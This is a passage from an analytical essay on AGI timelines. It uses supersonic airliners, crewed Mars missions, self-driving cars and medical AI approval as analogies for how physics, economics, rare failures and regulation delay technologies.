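Office of Rep. Troy Nehls' *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026) presents the congressman's bill as the remedy for FAA regulations that he says have held back supersonic flight for decades. The ban did shrink the market by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and a manufacturer that sells fewer aircraft has to recover more of its development cost from each one. If a new airliner costs $10 billion to develop, the manufacturer must recover $100 million per aircraft if it sells 100, but only $10 million if it sells 1,000. The lack of take-off noise standards also did harm, because a designer who doesn't know the noise limit cannot settle the shape of the engine. An engine with a wide fan is quieter on the runway but adds drag at supersonic speed.

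But the ban did not apply over the oceans, and nobody built a successor for those routes either. Concorde's range was about 7,200 kilometres and Los Angeles to Tokyo is 8,800, so fuel consumption had already ruled out much of the Pacific market. In January 1973, shortly before the FAA adopted the ban, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde. The airlines could expect the ban because the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but Pan Am cited range, payload and operating cost as its reasons.

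No noise law stopped the Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, but it still failed. It flew passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, entirely over land and with the government's full support. Aeroflot ended the service in 1978 after 55 passenger flights. The aircraft was unreliable and used a lot of fuel, so its failure can't be put down to fuel alone.

Certification explains even less. Concorde got its certificates in late 1975, more than six years after its first flight, and still found no other buyers. The X-59 was years late even though, as an experimental aircraft, it needed no type certificate. Overture has not yet reached the stage where the FAA decides whether to certify it. Permission to run tests is cheap by industry standards, since the FAA estimates that applying for a special authorisation costs an operator about $111,000.

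Companies have more often failed for lack of money or interest. Aerion, an American firm designing a supersonic business jet, reported a backlog of more than $11 billion but closed in 2021 because it could not raise the capital to build the jet. Rolls-Royce stopped working on an engine for Overture in 2022 and said the supersonic market was not a priority.

High running costs and a small market therefore did more than certification to leave Concorde without a successor, and the overland ban made that market smaller. Certification still has a larger effect than the record of refusals suggests, because investors consider its expected cost before committing money. But even without certification, a supersonic airliner would burn several times as much fuel per seat as a subsonic one. This weakens the claim that AGI will come sooner because it needs no regulatory approval, a claim that newer laws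 on frontier AI also complicate. It also draws attention to whether anyone is paying for the technology, a difference that people mention less often.

### Paying customers

AI companies have far more customers than any supersonic project has had. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by July 2026, and that Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September. Boom has quoted a list price of $200 million for Overture, so $100 billion a year would buy 500 aircraft annually.

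The growth also surprised superforecasters, who had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

Revenue affects when AGI arrives because it pays for the next attempt. An airliner earns nothing until it is certified, which is why Aerion could have a large order backlog but no money. An AI company can sell each model along the way. Boom is trying to get the same advantage by selling turbines to data centres before its airliner exists. However, the cost of running AI models takes a large share of the revenue they bring in.

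Concorde usually comes up in arguments about AGI as a warning against extending a trend. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine extended the rise in travel speeds since 1820 and projected that people would travel faster than light by 1982. Those who reject the comparison with AGI say that Concorde worked but cost too much to keep safe, and that few people would pay its fares to save a few hours, whereas the returns from AGI would be obvious and far larger. They add that some of the people racing to build AGI have a nearly religious commitment to it and would continue even if it made no commercial sense, much as earlier societies built pyramids. One reply is that Concorde was also a pyramid in this sense, because governments built it, it lost money and it led to nothing further.

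That rejoinder is right about Concorde. National ambition was enough to get a supersonic airliner flying, but not enough to persuade airlines to buy more of them. Poor economics would therefore be a weak reason to think that nobody will ever build AGI, but a better reason to doubt that it would spread quickly once built.

A sceptic can also object that today's revenue comes from today's models. Companies pay for help with programming, writing and customer service, and may be content with cheaper versions of the same help. Aviation is a close precedent. Airlines were earning plenty from jet travel when Concorde appeared, but most of their passengers wanted lower fares more than higher speeds, so airlines put the money into larger, more efficient subsonic aircraft.

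This is only a moderately strong objection about demand. A system that could do nearly any office job for less than the salary would almost by definition have buyers, so the doubt is mainly about what it would cost to run. The objection is stronger when it concerns feasibility. Patel's complaint that current models lack basic learning abilities would apply whether their makers earned $10 billion a year or $200 billion. Revenue lets a company hire more researchers and try more ideas, which should shorten the search if the missing ability is within reach of current methods, but it doesn't show whether it is. Boom's engineers at least know from Concorde that a supersonic airliner can fly, whereas AI developers have no earlier AGI to copy.

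## Crewed missions to Mars: physical limits on a well-understood goal

A crewed Mars landing has no precedent either, but its planners can specify most of what the trip involves, because astronomers know the orbits and robots have measured the planet's air, soil and radiation. This makes it a good case for studying how a physical barrier affects a projected date.

### Orbits, landing, radiation and return

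Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth laps Mars every 780 days, or about 26 months. Only once in each of these cycles are the planets positioned so that a spacecraft can make the crossing in six to nine months on relatively little fuel. The next such launch window opens in late 2028 or early 2029, according to Analytics Insight's *SpaceX Delays 2026 Mars Mission, Shifts Starship Focus to NASA Moon Landing*. Counting that one, eleven windows remain before 2051.

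A team whose Mars lander crashes may find the fault in weeks, but it still has to wait for the next launch window. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is developing the Starship rocket, gave this as a reason to build on the Moon first. Starlust's *SpaceX pauses Mars plans, shifts focus on building a 'self-growing city'* quotes him as saying that Moon launches are possible every ten days and the trip takes two days, so "we can iterate much faster". That is about 78 chances to reach the Moon for each chance to reach Mars. A rich company could send several ships to Mars in one window, but they would all be in flight before the first one landed, and engineers could then change only their software.

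Landing is the least developed part of the trip. The heaviest payload that has landed safely on Mars is NASA's Perseverance rover, at about one tonne. Palaszewski (2021), in *Mars Landing Vehicles*, puts the payloads for human missions at 5 to 25 tonnes each. Robertson, Studak and colleagues concluded in a NASA design study that a human landing needs nearly twenty times more payload and ten times better precision. Precision matters because a crew that lands far from its supplies or return vehicle is in serious danger.

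The air pressure on Mars is less than 1% of Earth's, so the air can overheat an arriving spacecraft but can't stop a heavy one. Size makes this worse. If engineers scale up a lander to 25 times the mass at the same density, its area grows only about 8.5 times, and each square metre of heat shield has to slow almost three times as much mass. Parachutes also scale badly, as R&D World's *Developing a Flight Strategy to Land Heavier Vehicles on Mars* (2019) explains, and the proposed replacement is to brake with rocket engines while still moving faster than sound. Munk and Cianciolo, of NASA, describe the methods for landing tens of tonnes as not yet demonstrated. (SpaceX's Falcon 9 boosters do something similar high above the Earth, where the air is about as thin.)

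A crew's radiation dose depends mostly on time. A detector on the Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day on the way to Mars and about 0.65 a day on the surface, where the planet blocks half the sky. NASA planners have outlined a mission for 2039 in which a crew of four would spend 760 to 850 days in transit and two of them would spend 30 Martian days on the surface. At 800 days in transit, the two who land would receive roughly 1,460 millisieverts, well over twice NASA's career limit of 600. A crew that travelled for 360 days and stayed for 500 would receive about 970, so the mission with the shorter stay carries the greater radiation risk. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 millisieverts adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer, which volunteers might well accept.

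The crew also has to leave. No spacecraft has ever launched from the surface of Mars into orbit, and Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026) reports that NASA has yet to decide whether the ascent vehicle should arrive with its fuel or make it there. The rocket equation shows why this matters:

mass at lift-off ÷ mass in orbit = e^(speed needed ÷ exhaust speed)

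Reaching a low Mars orbit takes about 4.1 kilometres per second, and an engine that burns methane and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 3.5 kilometres per second. A vehicle must therefore weigh e^1.17, or 3.2, times as much at launch as it does in orbit, so every tonne that reaches orbit needs 2.2 tonnes of propellant. A ten-tonne vehicle would need 22 tonnes, which would nearly fill one of the largest landers in NASA's plans. About 17 of those tonnes would be oxygen, which a machine can extract from the Martian air. An experiment on Perseverance produced 122 grams this way in two years. Making methane also requires hydrogen, most likely from buried ice, and Muir thinks engineers are at least a decade from even a small trial of extracting water on Mars.

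| | Fixed by nature | Open to money or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Launch windows | A cheap crossing every 26 months | More ships per window; stronger engines that can leave at other times |
| Trip length | The distances and the orbits | Faster ships, perhaps with nuclear propulsion |
| Landing | Thin air | Developing and testing landers that brake with engines |
| Radiation | The dose per day in deep space | Time in transit; the dose a space agency will accept |
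| Return | Mars's gravity | Shipping the fuel or building a plant to make it |

None of the limits in the middle column rules out the trip, but they make it more expensive and slow down the tests, and people then decide whether to pay. In 1969 NASA considered preparing for a crewed mission as early as the 1980s. According to Space Daily, the most ambitious version required the agency's budget to more than double by 1980, and the space stations and lunar base planned as earlier steps were not funded on that schedule. NASA estimates that a new capability for human spaceflight takes 5 to 15 years to develop. By that estimate, two such projects in succession would take at most 30 years, and 57 have passed since 1969. Physics alone probably accounts for no more than half the wait, although it also makes the mission so expensive.

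### The latest dates for a landing

NASA has no official date for landing people on Mars. Its *Moon to Mars Architecture*, by its own description, "isn't a mission, a manifest, or a set of requirements". The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency paused its planned station in lunar orbit to concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface. The closest thing to a government forecast is from NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who spoke in July of putting four astronauts on Mars within 10 to 15 years, or between 2036 and 2041. He described nuclear propulsion as the route that needs the fewest miracles. In 2017, according to TIME, NASA's estimate was 2034.

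Musk has given many dates for sending people to Mars. In 2017 he suggested that they could land in 2024, and in 2020 he was "highly confident" of 2026. In September 2024 he expected uncrewed landings in two years and crewed flights in four, according to *SpaceX will start launching Starships to Mars in 2026, Elon Musk says*. Six months later he said 2029 was possible and 2031 more likely, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX's First Mission to Mars Will Launch Next Year*. Each date for a crewed mission was four to seven years away when he gave it.

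SpaceX planned to send five uncrewed Starships carrying Tesla robots to Mars in 2026, but Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* describes a series of catastrophic test failures and an overdue lunar lander that SpaceX owes NASA. In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would put the Moon first. He wrote that a city there might take less than 10 years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). Starship has since reached orbit, but it still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*).

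Musk gave his most recent estimate for landing people on Mars in July 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported it in *马斯克再次更新人类登陆火星时间表，称“大约5至7年后”能实现* (2026) as about five to seven years away, with the first ship arriving a few years earlier. Less than five months later, in early December, he hoped to land a Starship with nobody on board in five to six years, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). That is roughly when he had said in July that the first people would land.

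The implications of the December forecast depend on the launch windows, which fall around the end of 2028, in early 2031 and in spring 2033. If an empty Starship leaves in 2031 and lands safely that autumn, a crew could leave in 2033 at the earliest and arrive around the end of that year. If the 2031 landing fails, or the first landing has to wait for the 2033 window, a crew can't leave before the middle of 2035. Both dates assume that SpaceX would send people after a single successful landing, without first showing that a ship can take off again.

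### Known and unknown principles

People who think AGI will come sooner than a Mars landing point out that AGI developers don't have to contend with launch windows or thin air. In *AGI and Superintelligence vs. Humans on Mars* (2020), a post on the blog New Savanna, Bill Benzon argues that a Mars mission has an advantage of its own, because engineers know enough to do a feasibility study. They understand the mechanics, chemistry and electronics, he says, and know a good deal about keeping a crew alive. They can also measure their relevant experience from the Moon landings, the space station and the Mars rovers against what the mission requires.

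Benzon thought nobody could do one for AGI because nobody knew the basic principles of intelligence. His example was machine translation. The systems of 2020 were impressive, but no one would trust them with a legal document, and no test showed in detail what they lacked. Benzon was sceptical about AGI, but he applied this point to other sceptics and himself too, and called the whole debate "tap-dancing and hand-waving". He argued that AGI is harder to date than a Mars landing, which leaves open whether it will come later.

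Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around the same time, is more pessimistic. It compares current AI to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aeroplanes changed the world and kept improving, but no amount of improvement would have got one to the Moon. That took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks adds that two hundred years ago nobody could have shown whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough, because nobody knew how the energy in the fuel compared with the pull of the Earth.

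Whether a chemical rocket can put people into orbit depends on the size of the planet. To reach Earth orbit, a rocket needs to gain about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for losses. If its exhaust speed is 3.5 kilometres per second, it must weigh about 15 times as much at lift-off as on arrival. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the required speed would roughly double, which would square the weight ratio to more than 200. Brooks doubts that today's chemical rockets could put people into orbit from such a planet. An engineer in 1820 had no way of knowing whether Earth was small enough, and Brooks thinks AI researchers are in a similar position.

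Altitude records show how misleading progress can be. Aeroplanes rose from a few metres in 1903 to nearly 38 kilometres in 1977, which was still only about a ten-thousandth of the way to the Moon. Astronomers had measured the distance, so anyone could see how little that was. AI has no such measurement, which also weakens Brooks's argument. He is sure that current methods will not reach human-level intelligence in the next hundred years, but nobody can know that the goal is far away without some measure of the distance. He admits that he held this belief before he found the analogy. A reader commenting on the essay objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas partial versions of intelligence are useful and teach researchers something on the way.

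A broader reply to both writers is that engineers have often built working machines before the theory existed. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first theory of what such engines could achieve until 1824. Similarly, since 2020 AI developers have got programs to translate, write software and answer expert questions mainly by training larger models on more data, without an agreed theory of intelligence.

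That record weakens the part of Benzon's argument that implies people must understand intelligence before they can build much of it. In 2020 he asked how anyone could make one machine that does the many different things a person can do, and answered "We haven't a clue". Developers found a way to build a machine that can do a surprising number of them without settling the theory of intelligence.

His point about feasibility studies has held up better. Robertson and colleagues can say how far Mars landers fall short, in tonnes and in precision, but no one can give a comparable figure for AGI. Patel can point to the models' poor learning abilities, but neither he nor his opponents can calculate how much work it would take to improve them. That is probably part of why Legg's forecast and the expert panel's are so far apart.

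Knowing the principles has not produced accurate dates for Mars either, but it has ruled out early ones. Anyone who understands the launch windows and the state of the landers can be nearly certain that nobody will walk on Mars in 2029, despite what Musk said in 2025. Nobody can rule out AGI in 2029 on similar grounds, unless limits on chips and electricity turn out to be equally strict.

### Unknown barriers

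A goal can face a physical barrier that nobody has discovered yet. Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual-motion machines, and nobody could name a law of nature that ruled them out until physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. Steam engines also had an undiscovered limit. By Carnot's reasoning, an engine that takes in heat at 100°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most about 21% of it into work. Newcomen's engines managed about 1%, too little for the limit to matter to him. Planners who thought they knew Mars were surprised in 2008, when a lander found perchlorates, toxic salts that Muir says cover much of the surface and that any crew will have to deal with.

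AGI can't be impossible in the way that perpetual motion is, since human brains already do the work AGI would do, on about 20 watts. But there may still be a barrier to reaching it with present methods or at an affordable cost. Steady progress makes it less likely that we will hit such a barrier soon, but can't rule out hitting one later. No orbit or atmosphere imposes a minimum wait on AGI, as they do on Mars missions. This is a good reason to take early dates for AGI more seriously than early dates for Mars, but a much weaker reason to expect those dates to be right.

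## Self-driving cars: software delayed by rare situations

Self-driving cars are the main counterexample to the claim that AGI will avoid the long delays of artificial hearts and Mars missions because it is software. By the early 2010s, engineers could buy cameras, laser sensors and fast computers, and they mainly lacked a program that could drive as well as a person. They also didn't have to wait for launch windows, as Mars missions do. Self-driving cars still didn't arrive on time.

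### Promises for 2020

Mitchell collects several of the promises. In a 2015 headline, *The Guardian* predicted that from 2020 its readers would become a "permanent backseat driver". In 2016 *Business Insider* forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and several carmakers planned to bring theirs to market in 2020. In 2019 Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, promised over a million cars with full self-driving within a year. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, announced plans in 2018 for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which it thought could provide a million trips a day.

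Brooks (2020) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that by the start of the target year, Waymo ran a taxi service with no driver in the vehicle in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and had about 1,500 users a month. A person monitored every ride remotely, and the cars did not run in the rain. Daimler's chairman had said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but in November 2019 the company announced a "reality check" because making them safe had proved harder than it expected.

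Some sceptics predicted the delay. Ari Allyn-Feuer wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars, which need no human backup within a set area and set conditions, would not be on the market or close to it by 2021 because of the many rare situations they would face. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, cite this forecast as evidence of good judgement, while admitting that some of Allyn-Feuer's other predictions failed. The forecast was right about the carmakers but slightly too strong, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News.

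Brooks was wrong in the other direction. In January 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and destination before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's passengers already choose where to go within large parts of several major cities, so he was too pessimistic by at least six years. (He might object that people still help the cars remotely.)

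How late the self-driving car was depends on whether the promise was that it would exist or that it would be widely used. A car that could carry the public without a driver arrived on schedule in 2020, in one metropolitan area, but wide use did not follow. Waymo and Tesla together now run about 5,800 robotaxis, or one for every 1,700 cars in the *Business Insider* forecast. At their pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars would drive about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive more than three trillion.

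The journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a bet in 2010 about the future of autonomous vehicles. It came due in March 2026, and Lee (2026) announced in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that he had won. Whether an optimist or a sceptic wins such a bet depends heavily on its wording, because by that month people could hail a driverless taxi in several American cities, but most Americans still could not.

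### Why the last part takes so long

A self-driving car can look nearly finished when it isn't. Suppose a car fails only in 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each of which occurs once in a million miles. It will then fail once every 1,000 miles on average, so a 20-mile demonstration has a 98% chance of finishing without a failure.

Google gave such a demonstration in 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel. Waymo did not open its service to the public there until 2025.

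In the model, fixing one kind of situation removes only a thousandth of the failures. To cut the failure rate tenfold, engineers must fix 900 kinds, and they need to drive about a million miles to encounter any particular one once. The problem is harder on real roads because some situations are rarer than others. Engineers encounter and fix the more common ones first, so those that remain are harder to find. To collect 100 failures to learn from, a team must drive 100,000 miles when the car fails every 1,000 miles, but a million miles when it fails every 10,000.

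Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team from 2017 to 2022, calls this the "march of nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Karpathy said that each nine takes about the same amount of work, and that his team got through perhaps two or three in five years.

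Under Karpathy's rule, each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, even though it needs ten times as much driving as the last. This is probably because the amount of driving available also grows. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Waymo took ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles and now covers that distance in less than three weeks. The rule is a summary of experience, and if a company's fleet stopped growing, each nine would probably take longer than the one before.

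The rule gives a rough estimate of how long self-driving cars should take to match human drivers. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so they complete 99.9996% of miles without one, or between five and six nines. A car that needed rescuing every ten miles would have one nine. At Karpathy's pace of two or three nines every five years, gaining the remaining 4.4 or so would take 7 to 11 years. That is close to the time it actually took, but Karpathy did not specify which failures he was counting, so the agreement may be partly luck.

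### Measuring rare failures

Developers also need to know how many nines they have. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as people, its developer needs a clean record so long that a fleet exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

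e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within about 20% would require roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

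By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about as far as the basic calculation requires. Nearly a fifth of those miles came in the previous three months. In January 2025, however, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a count of deaths that ignores fault has to include the crash.

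The calculation also assumes that the same version of the software drives all the miles. Waymo has changed its software many times, and miles driven by the 2021 version are little help in estimating how often the 2026 version will kill someone. At its pace in the spring of 2026, the fleet takes 16 months to drive 275 million miles. An engineer can rewrite part of the program in a day and then wait more than a year for direct evidence about deaths. This delay removes much of the advantage that software has over an artificial heart.

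Developers can shorten the wait by testing each version in simulation, which is good for checking whether old mistakes recur but covers only situations that someone has recorded or imagined. They can also count less severe crashes. On the streets where Waymo operates, crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are about 20 times as common as deaths, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show human-level performance on that measure.

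### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo carries passengers in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), including Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where it opened in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the previous year's total. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in the spring of 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). That is still only about 71,000 a day, compared with the million a day it was planning in 2018. FutureSearch thinks Waymo is very unlikely to meet its more recent target of a million a week by the end of 2026.

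The evidence on safety comes mainly from Waymo's own comparison with human drivers. Its researchers count the crashes involving a Waymo that the company must report to the federal government, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, they use police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same cities, on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They adjust the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raise the rate for injury crashes because about a third of them go unreported.

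| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three of the most serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The gap is widest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It is narrower for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 and the expected number was 169. Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this work, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a scientific journal when the fleet had covered 56.7 million miles.

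The comparison probably makes Waymo look safer than it is. TechSpot notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven with no passengers to injure. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver's record. But only very large errors could explain the gap between 58 serious crashes and three, and Waymo's cars are very likely safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate.

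Waymo's cars drove on Californian freeways for years before the company offered the public freeway rides in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the cars had 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. The company took its cars off freeways and recalled the software. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that in November, despite the corrections, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo also restricted its freeway service elsewhere.

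The company's other recalls involved rare situations too. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* mentions flooded roads, stopped school buses, chains, gates, utility poles and vehicles under tow. Most human drivers cope with such things even when no driving lesson has prepared them.

Tesla started later and has grown quickly. It began with about a dozen supervised cars in June 2025, and Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in December 2026. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla runs robotaxis with no safety monitor aboard. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring. In one week in October, Tesla drove more than Waymo's spring average in Austin.

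Self-driving remains a fully deferred goal for privately owned cars. In October 2026, seven years after Musk expected a million self-driving cars within a year, Tesla was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars "next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

### Whether permits set the pace

A company needs approval from two agencies to run robotaxis in California. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers. New DMV rules add safety criteria for permits and set standards for the staff who assist cars remotely (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

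These approvals have recently delayed Waymo. On 28 January 2026 it asked to expand into more of California and to use a new vehicle, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) agreed on 14 August, 198 days later. Meanwhile, Waymo could not charge Californian passengers for rides in the new vehicle, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026). Waymo had hoped to carry its first riders in San Diego in mid-2026 and did so in September.

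A delay of a few months cannot explain a gap of several years. Permits to test with a driver have been easy to get. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies that hold one, down from a high of 58, but only six have received permits to test without a driver and only three have received permits to deploy. Most of the companies allowed to test on public roads therefore never ran cars without a driver, and many gave up.

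Driverless taxis were also slow to arrive in states with lighter rules than California's, which suggests that permits were not the main obstacle. A 2017 Texas law let companies run driverless cars without a state permit, but nobody ran a regular driverless service there until the end of 2022. Arizona's rules were also light, but Waymo still spent years testing near Phoenix with people behind the wheel. Lighter rules do seem to affect where companies expand once they have a working car, since most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida.

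Regulators have affected self-driving cars most by withdrawing permission after a failure. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a little over a year later. The freeway order against Waymo also followed a technical fault. In both cases regulators acted because the car had failed in a rare situation, so removing the approval requirement would not have fixed the fault.

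### Driving compared with other cognitive work

Self-driving cars show that software can be years late even when neither regulation nor physical limits cause the delay. How strongly this counts against AGI arriving soon depends on whether other cognitive work must be as reliable as driving.

Much of it probably needs fewer nines, because a failed attempt can often be caught and repeated. A driver gets one attempt at each moment on the road, and a mistake can kill someone before anybody notices it, but a programmer can run the code, watch it fail and try again. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task 90% of the time, its failures are independent, and a reliable check can tell success from failure. Three attempts will then all fail only once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The user gains two nines by paying for up to three runs, whereas Karpathy's team needed several years to gain two nines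 in driving.

Human performance is also an easier standard to match in most jobs than in driving. People drive about 265,000 miles for each injury crash, but few accountants can process 265,000 entries without a serious mistake. Employers expect errors, so they already use reviews, backups and second opinions. An AI system that made as many mistakes as a competent employee could work under the same checks.

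However, both conditions on the retry calculation can fail. Copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes, as when three Waymos entered the same closure, so a second attempt may repeat the first error. Many tasks also lack a reliable check. A test can show whether a program runs, but nobody can quickly verify a business strategy or a legal judgement, and some actions, such as sending money to a fraudster, are hard to undo. Karpathy himself thinks that serious software work resembles driving, because a single error can expose the private records of millions of people. Long tasks also require very reliable AI agents, since a project of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time will finish without an error only 37% of the time.

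AGI also has to do a much wider range of work. A robotaxi does one job in places its developer has chosen, and Waymo could begin in a dry suburb with wide roads and add cities one at a time. AGI, by definition, must handle nearly all cognitive work, including the rare situations of every occupation. Developers can release AI for the easy parts of each job first, as Waymo did with cities, but that would be useful narrow AI and not yet AGI.

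A deeper disagreement is about what causes the long tail. A human driver who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones and flashing lights still understands that workers are in the road. Mitchell draws on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that it is comparatively easy to make machines match adults on intelligence tests and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. People are largely unaware of the knowledge they use to do easy things, so they underestimate how much a machine would need.

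An optimist can use this to argue that driving was an unusually bad case. It depends heavily on perception and quick physical judgement, and the programs that struggled with it had been trained on little except driving. A model trained on a large part of everything people have written has the advantage of many descriptions of floods, school buses and roadworks in its training data, and may need fewer examples of each. A sceptic can reply that training on descriptions of a situation is different from recognising it in time, and that AGI would need sound judgement in unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet shown how to guarantee. Waymo's trouble with construction zones is only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, because its software has a much narrower job than a general AI model.

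The history gives a rough idea of how long such a delay might last. Waymo's public service in Phoenix came about five years after Mahan's ride in Austin, and service in 15 cities took eleven. If the AI agents of 2025 were at the stage that Google's car had reached in 2015, the equivalent of today's robotaxis would arrive in 2036. These systems would outperform people at much of the work they were allowed to do, but would still fail in situations that an ordinary employee would handle. If the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the better match for the 2015 car, the date would be 2033. Both dates fall between Legg's forecast for minimal AGI and the expert panel's median for its much stricter milestone. The starting year is a guess, and a single case can't show that AGI would take the same time. But a delay of this length would mean that AGI arrives later than people who expect it before 2030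 think, though not several decades from now.

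## Medical AI and frontier-model law: when software needs approval

Waymo needed California's permission to carry passengers, but not to write a driving program. The rules for medical software are similar but stricter. An American company can develop any program it likes for reading X-rays and scans, but it can't sell the program for that purpose until the FDA has authorised it. If the need for approval is what delays useful software, there should be evidence of this in radiology.

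### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies present-day AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, which uses such networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. In Inside Story's fuller version of the remark, he allowed that "it might be ten years", a period that ended in late 2026.

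The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction about the software from his advice about training, though sceptics often conflate the two. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, says Hinton predicted that AI would automate all radiology jobs by 2021, which is stronger than what Hinton said. But Hinton also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, so he plainly expected the jobs to disappear.

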